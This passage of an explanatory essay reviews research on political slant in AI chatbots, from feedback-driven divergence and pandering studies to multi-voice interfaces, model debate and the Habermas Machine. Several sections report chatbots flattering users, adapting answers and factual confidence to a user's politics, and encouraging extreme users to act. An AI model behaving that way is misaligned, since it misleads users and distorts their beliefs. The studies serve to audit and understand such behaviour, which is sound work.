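If training on feedback from separate audiences makes models diverge, mixing the feedback should reduce the divergence. In the smaller Qwen model, Törnberg and colleagues replaced a growing share of each copy's own audience with a sample of the general public. With fully separate audiences, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of new questions. This fell to 21.3% when a quarter of the feedback came from the general public, 16.9% with half, 10.0% with three-quarters and 3.8% with all of it. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the decline is steady and large.

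A developer could also strengthen the pull to neutral, which researchers call regularisation. In the derivation above, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 lifts the threshold for α from 2.9 to about 4.9, higher than α in any of the four cases in the table. Stronger regularisation also dampened the differences in the simulations.

But if most of a company's users are Republicans, pooling their feedback adds little balance. The researchers suggest that companies could share reference data, evaluation standards or independent audits, and that governments might have to help, because competitors want to protect their data and please their own customers.

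Somebody would also have to decide whose preferences count in the pool. Chatbot users are younger than the public as a whole. According to Pew Research Center, 66% of American adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. If every user rated answers equally often, the pool would count the average young adult almost three times as heavily as the average older one. Weighting by population would correct that, but averaging could still erase a minority's view. The pull to neutral raises the same problem, because the developer has to decide what counts as neutral.

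### Different answers from the same system

A company might avoid losing users to rivals by having one system give each user answers that suit their politics. Törnberg and colleagues tried to train models to do this on equal numbers of Democratic and Republican preferences, each labelled with the user's party. Changing the stated party then changed Mistral's answers to 19–24% of new questions, but Qwen's to only 3–4%. Mistral's separately trained copies had disagreed least and Qwen's most, so a model that adapts more to each user might drift less towards one audience. One run per model is too little to establish this.

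Commercial chatbots already adapt to their users' politics. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in conversations with simulated users about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. DeepSeek played the users as five characters, ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in cranky, curious and sympathetic versions. The characters revealed their politics only through their arguments. In 60 to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. They accommodated the more extreme characters most, and encouraged some of them to take action in the real world.

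The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its simulated users were unusually persistent. They had instructions to convince the chatbot and to end the conversation with a code word once they had succeeded or given up. Most people who ask about vaccines are not trying to win an argument. Also, a chatbot that agreed with the mainstream liberal character that American elections are secure may have been accurate rather than pandering. The varying confidence in identical facts is harder to excuse, because the evidence for a fact does not depend on who asks.

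The effect is much smaller in people's real accounts. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives more detail on the Princeton team's test of ChatGPT's memory before the midterms. With memory on, answers were at least one point closer to the user's party on a seven-point scale in 19% of comparisons, and at least one point further away in 14%. For Democrats, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. The political lean of the sources and the tone towards each candidate didn't change, so the slant probably came from what the answers emphasised, which users would miss if they checked only the links.

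The two studies probably differ so much because the simulated users in effect announced their views with every message, while real people's past conversations are mostly about other things. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) supports this explanation, as it found that a user's stated ideology affected the answers of every model tested more than any other biographical detail.

AI systems differ widely in how they respond to a user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested systems from six developers in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative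 users and almost nobody else, though it did not adopt those users' views.

Timoneda also had the users ask whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six systems agreed with each user. So the systems that held back on abortion were able to agree with people, but their developers or training had made abortion an exception. On Nazism and climate change, five of the six held the same position for everyone, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Grok also went further than the others in guessing users' views. After a conversation about abortion, it tailored its answer on gun control to users who had never mentioned guns.

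Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. Grok's owner has repeatedly adjusted Grok's politics on purpose, which is a simpler explanation than the spiral, though the spiral could also produce such a change in a system with a growing Republican audience.

### Advice that flatters

A chatbot can please users without telling outright lies. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes this with an economic model in which an AI knows more about some fact than the person it advises. The AI is designed to be accurate but also to leave the person feeling well off, so it tilts its advice towards what that person would like to believe.

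People who expect an AI to tilt its answers toward their politics can correct for part of the tilt. If a voter knows that her chatbot always understates the cost of free childcare by £2 billion, she can add £2 billion and get the true figure. But in Egorov and Sonin's model, the AI also makes its messages depend less on the facts. If the chatbot answers "about £5 billion" whether the true cost is £4 billion or £9 billion, she can't tell which is right. Even a wary user learns less than she would from an adviser who cared only about accuracy. People who don't expect the tilt mistake flattery for information, and their beliefs about the facts begin to follow their political preferences.

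In the model, the distortion matters least when people already believe what they want to be true, and most when their beliefs and wishes diverge. This runs against the usual worry about echo chambers. A supporter of free childcare who is sure that it is cheap has few doubts for a chatbot to soothe. A supporter who fears that it is expensive is easier to please with a low figure, but she also has the most need of an accurate one.

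This theory has not yet been tested on chatbots. Egorov and Sonin propose a test that varies the user's preferences and prior beliefs separately. Bisbee and colleagues varied both together in their characters. Their populist, for instance, distrusted vaccine regulators and also argued for the right to question them. An auditor could instead pose as a user who wants free childcare but expects the policy to cost too much, and compare the chatbot's answer with the one it gives a supporter who expects the policy to be cheap.

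### A market of openly partisan AIs

If AI systems differ politically, companies could say so and let people choose. Andrew Hall, the Stanford professor who studied perceived slant, told Harrison that this would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone and users would feel less coerced. He also asked whether an AI chosen for its values is good for people if it tells them only what they already believe. Rozado, who fears that users will sort themselves by politics, would prefer systems that are accurate on facts and neutral on lawful differences of value.

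Openly partisan AI systems have an advantage over those that pander to each user. Someone who uses a system called conservative can expect a conservative slant and allow for it, but a user whose chatbot quietly adapts to them has no such label. Journalists and researchers can also compare two openly different systems by asking both the same question. To detect pandering, they have to pose as many different users or, like the Princeton team, get access to real accounts.

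Labels help only if accurate, though. Brookings tested two overtly political chatbots alongside five mainstream ones and reports that the newer conservative products perform unevenly. In the *Washington Post*'s test, Gab's supposedly conservative Arya often gave only the left-leaning side. People who choose a system because they share its values may also be the least inclined to discount what it tells them.

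It is less certain that people want partisan systems. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, most participants chose the bot from their own side, but they had no neutral option. They had also seen examples of the news outlets each bot would use, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, so they may have been choosing familiar outlets more than an AI. Hall reports in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that Democrats and Republicans each preferred answers from their own side to those from the other, but liked neutral answers most. Hall also cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics, although these left them less informed. People may approve of neutrality when they judge a single answer but still drift towards chatbots that agree with them in daily use.

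Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans who used chatbots for information about the midterms wanted to check things they had heard elsewhere, far more than wanted suggestions on how to vote. A partisan system has no obvious advantage for checking a claim, and its slant could distort the answer.

People in He and colleagues' experiments followed even the other side's bot, whether it was right or wrong, so the harm from partisan systems may depend more on their accuracy than on their values. Some partisan behaviour in commercial systems changes in response to evidence. In Convovo's test, Grok was more likely to choose a Democrat if the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment, according to IBTimes UK.

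Letting people choose between openly different AI systems is easiest to defend on questions of value. A left-wing adviser and a right-wing one could reasonably disagree about whether the state should pay for childcare, as long as both gave the same estimate of what it would cost. Competition alone will not keep the estimates the same. If supporters of state-funded childcare reward the system that gives a low figure and opponents reward the one that gives a high figure, their feedback could lead the systems to disagree on the facts as well.

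## Putting disagreeing AI systems together

An interface could show users answers from both a left-wing chatbot and a right-wing one. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose something similar, an interface in which several characters answer each question. They argue that when a chatbot gives a single finished answer in a single confident voice, users do less of their own thinking, absorb whatever political slant the answer has, and seldom encounter the views of minorities or other cultures.

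### Several voices from one model

In their mock-up, a sceptic, an optimist, a fact-checker and a philosopher respond side by side. If a user asks about free childcare, the optimist might describe parents returning to work, the sceptic might ask who would staff the nurseries, and the fact-checker might correct both on the cost. The interface never merges the answers into one, so the user has to weigh them.

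Ghosh and colleagues list eight choices that a designer of such an interface has to make. One is how many characters to include, and they point to role-playing games, which typically keep three to five voices active. In politics, it probably matters more who picks the characters. Users may choose only the disagreement they find comfortable, while a company would be deciding which views deserve to be included. The characters' labels matter too, since people could read the same argument differently when it comes from a "Republican" than when it comes from a "sceptic".

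All the characters would typically run on the same model, which is cheaper but limits their disagreement to what that model can portray. The review cites work by Shi and Haupt, who had models simulate the positions of 277 professional philosophers and found that the simulated philosophers agreed on questions that divide the real ones. It also cites evidence that a model drifts away from an assigned character within about eight turns. A panel that begins with four views could therefore end with all four characters expressing the same view in different tones. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, although their answers also resemble one another.

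The proposal is untested. Ghosh and colleagues only reviewed other people's research. Some of that research suggests that an interface can make people think harder. In one experiment with 94 university students, those whose chatbot asked probing questions got better marks for their research projects than those with an ordinary chatbot. But the questioning chatbot had only one voice, so the experiment did not test the effect of hearing several that disagree.

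The review describes two studies with several voices. In the first, models that discussed a task in different roles produced more original ideas than one model that went through the roles alone, but the study did not measure how people reacted to the ideas. In the second, by Song and others (2025), groups of AI agents changed people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Ghosh and colleagues cite this partly as support for their proposal. Yet a later paper from the same research group describes the result as conformity, because people tended to go along with agents that made similar arguments. The closest experiment therefore tested voices that agree, and it mainly shows a danger, since three characters who favour free childcare may look like a majority even though one model wrote them all.

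Very few studies have directly tested what happens when one person sees two AI systems disagree about politics. A fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues came close, since some participants used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, but it measured the effect of one verdict at a time. A proper test would randomly assign people to read one system's answer, two conflicting answers from different systems, or a single balanced answer containing the arguments from both. The third group is essential because Stray and colleagues' balanced answers already pleased both sides, so the test would need to show whether a second system adds anything beyond presenting both sides' arguments.

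### Chatbots that break party expectations

A few experiments have instead varied whom a single chatbot claims to speak for. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. Each then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other party and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might meet a "Republican" who opposed them too.

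The researchers measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on scales from 0 to 100. The gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. They also asked how far apart the parties seemed on the chosen issue. The table compares each group with people whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them. The −0.9 follows from the paper's other figures.

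| Chatbot | Gap in warmth | Perceived gap on the issue | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.9 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

The chatbot from the other party that agreed with people worked best, mostly because people warmed to the other party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, nearly three-quarters of the change came from people cooling towards their own party, which some people may not see as an improvement. Among Republicans, only the Democratic chatbot that agreed with them had a statistically significant effect. The result in the third row is doubtful because the effect on warmth disappeared when the researchers left out people who had misunderstood the chatbot's position. People's opinions on the issue barely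 changed in any group.

Trust in AI was lower in all three groups than in the comparison group. Kim and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it can't show whether the surprising chatbots lowered trust or the agreeable one raised it. Either way, a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to choose the agreeable chatbot.

At least four weeks later, nearly all the differences had disappeared. The main exception was that people whose own side had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on that issue. The experiment also didn't measure whether people's perceptions of the parties had become more accurate. The chatbot took whatever position the experimental condition required, so it could presumably make the parties look close on an issue that divides them.

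### Talking to the other side's chatbot

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy. They told a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party, without scripting its positions, and asked participants to find out what that party thinks. Their five studies involved 3,960 American partisans.

The first study tested whether people would agree to such a conversation. Participants chose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and spending some time contemplating their own death, and they had to carry out their last choice. On average, they found a conversation with a person as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death, and one with a chatbot as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes.

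In the second study, 500 people guessed how the other party would answer six questions about green consumption, talked to that party's chatbot for ten minutes, then guessed again. Democrats' first guesses were far off. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican mildly favoured them. After the conversation, Democrats' guesses improved a lot and Republicans' improved slightly. Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100, though this study had no comparison group.

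The chatbots represented their parties poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and their chatbot 3.08, while real Democrats averaged 4.15 and theirs 4.58. Both chatbots exaggerated the difference between the parties. The Republican one still helped because Democrats' own guesses were further off. As Lira Luttges and colleagues put it, a guide has only to be "less wrong than the learner". That explanation works less well for Republicans, whose average guess about Democrats was already closer to the truth than the Democratic chatbot was. Perhaps the chatbot corrected the worst individual guesses, but when voters already know a subject well, this kind of exaggeration could make them less accurate.

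The later studies had comparison groups. Democrats who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 out of 100, compared with 17.0 among those who had argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs. In another study, 67% of people who had talked to the other party's chatbot chose a real conversation with a member of that party over contemplating death, compared with 61% of the cats-and-dogs group. In the last study, the gain in warmth was 9.75 points immediately, but a week later it was 1.03 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a different analysis, better suited to the many people who gave ratings near zero, about a fifth of the effect remained.

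These effects on warmth are larger than any that Kim and colleagues found, even though they could design their chatbots to surprise people. One reason may be the comparison conversation, since a chat about pets differs more from a political conversation than a chat with an agreeable member of one's own party does. The task may also matter, because people asked to find out what Republicans think have no position to defend.

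### Rehearsing before a real discussion

A chatbot that disagrees might also prepare someone for a discussion with a person. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants, recruited as students, discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot always opposed them, always supported them, or offered one argument for each side. They then discussed the same question in writing with a person.

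| Chatbot | Changed their stated position after the chatbot | Later remarks that agreed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the participant | 59% (16 of 27) | 31% |
| Gave both sides | 31% (9 of 29) | 39% |
| Supported the participant | 33% (9 of 27) | 49% |

The opposing chatbot clearly changed more minds than the balanced one. Its lead over the supportive chatbot is less certain. The paper describes that difference as not significant in its text but significant in its summary of findings, and the counts fall just short of the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.056). The measure is also noisy, because a third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything they wrote still changed their stated position.

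In this experiment too, opposition had drawbacks. People trusted the opposing chatbot less, and in the discussion afterwards they agreed with the other person less often than people whose chatbot had supported them. Arguing with a chatbot may make people both readier to reconsider their views and more argumentative. But the other person was a member of the research team, who followed a script of disagreement and then moved towards consensus, so the experiment provides little evidence about how two ordinary people would get on after both had practised with a chatbot.

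### When models argue with each other

Reading several answers takes effort, and Ghosh and colleagues admit that some users may tire of it. A company could reduce that effort by having the models debate each other and showing users only the conclusion.

AI safety researchers have proposed debate between models for a related purpose, to help a human judge find mistakes she would miss alone. This depends on the judge recognising the better argument, and a model may be a bad judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that decide legal questions, suggests that a model given only one side can be persuaded even if it cannot evaluate arguments. Such a model should find two competing arguments equally convincing. So if one chatbot persuades another in conversation, this may be only because the second was given no competing argument.

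A model's bias can also skew the political debates it simulates. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues had models argue as Republicans and Democrats. The characters tended to move towards the model's default views, whichever side they were supposed to represent. When the researchers retrained the model to have a different bias, the characters moved towards that bias instead. So if two characters end a debate in agreement, it may only be because they share a model.

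Groups of models can also develop preferences that none of them had before. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models and had each choose a name from a list. A pair scored points if the two choices matched, and each model had access only to its own recent rounds. Populations settled on a single name without central instruction. Some names won more often than others, even where individual models had shown no preference at the start, and a minority of models that always chose another name could overturn the convention.

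Choosing an arbitrary name is very different from forming a political opinion, and these models were rewarded for matching each other's choices. Still, the result means auditors who test each model separately could miss a bias that appears only when the models interact.

A simple calculation shows how little an agreement reached in conversation may be worth. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no factual question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree 68% of the time. When they do, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. In the remaining 32% of cases they disagree. Now let them talk until they agree, and let q be the probability that the model with the right answer wins the argument:

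share of agreed answers that are right = 0.64 + 0.32q

| Chance that the right model wins (q) | Agreement after talking | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 75% | 100% | 88% |

If being right doesn't make a model more likely to win the argument, the models always end up agreeing but are right no more often than either was alone. If the wrong model usually argues better, conferring makes them less accurate. Agreement justifies 94% confidence only if the models agreed before reading each other's answers, and the figure is lower if they share sources. An interface that lets models confer should therefore keep their first answers visible and show which model changed its answer, and why.

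When models compromise on a question of values, such as who should pay for childcare, somebody still has to ask voters whether they would accept the result, because the models' agreement doesn't show that any voter would.

### An AI that mediates between people

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, does ask people for their views. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) on British adults, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

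Each member privately writes a short opinion. One language model then drafts many possible group statements. A second model, trained on how earlier participants ranked such statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to revise the statement, and the members vote again, without ever talking to one another.

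The rule for counting votes is a political choice. Suppose three members of a five-person group rank the majority's draft first, a compromise second and the minority's draft last, while the other two rank them in reverse. The majority's draft beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, the ranked voting method the system uses. A rule based only on how the least satisfied member ranks each draft would select the compromise, because nobody ranks it last. Rules of this kind were tried in an earlier version of the system.

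The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many members held them, and its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Independent readers also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference between the machine's and the humans' statements in how fairly they summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators had some training and a chance to win a bonus, but they were ordinary participants,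 not professionals, and could not revise their statements after criticism, so the result does not show that the machine would do better than an experienced mediator working in person.

After deliberation, the members' positions moved closer together, which did not happen in groups that simply exchanged opinions. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample, and no sign that bias in the machine's statements explained the shifts.

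Critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be organised around consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's objection that the training data and the voting rule each build in an idea of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure very controlled because participants cannot interact directly. People who never meet can state their views without embarrassment, but they have less opportunity to build the trust that may be needed to carry out a compromise.

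Several of the machine's makers accept part of this. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write that the original system combined opinions without judging their substance. If all five members believed the same false claim about crime, the statement could repeat it with everyone's approval. They also warn that a system trying to please very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

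They suggest dividing a group of 1,000 into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. Participants could inspect every stage, which they could not do if the machine processed all the opinions at once. But the result would depend on who sits together. A 30% minority spread evenly would have three people at every table, and its view would disappear in the first stage if each table followed its majority. If the same people sat together, they would fill 30 tables and their view would reach the second stage.

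*Habermolt* (2026) addresses another limit, which is that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however quickly the machine drafts. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time but bring back the problem of models agreeing among themselves, unless the people they represent still voted on the result.
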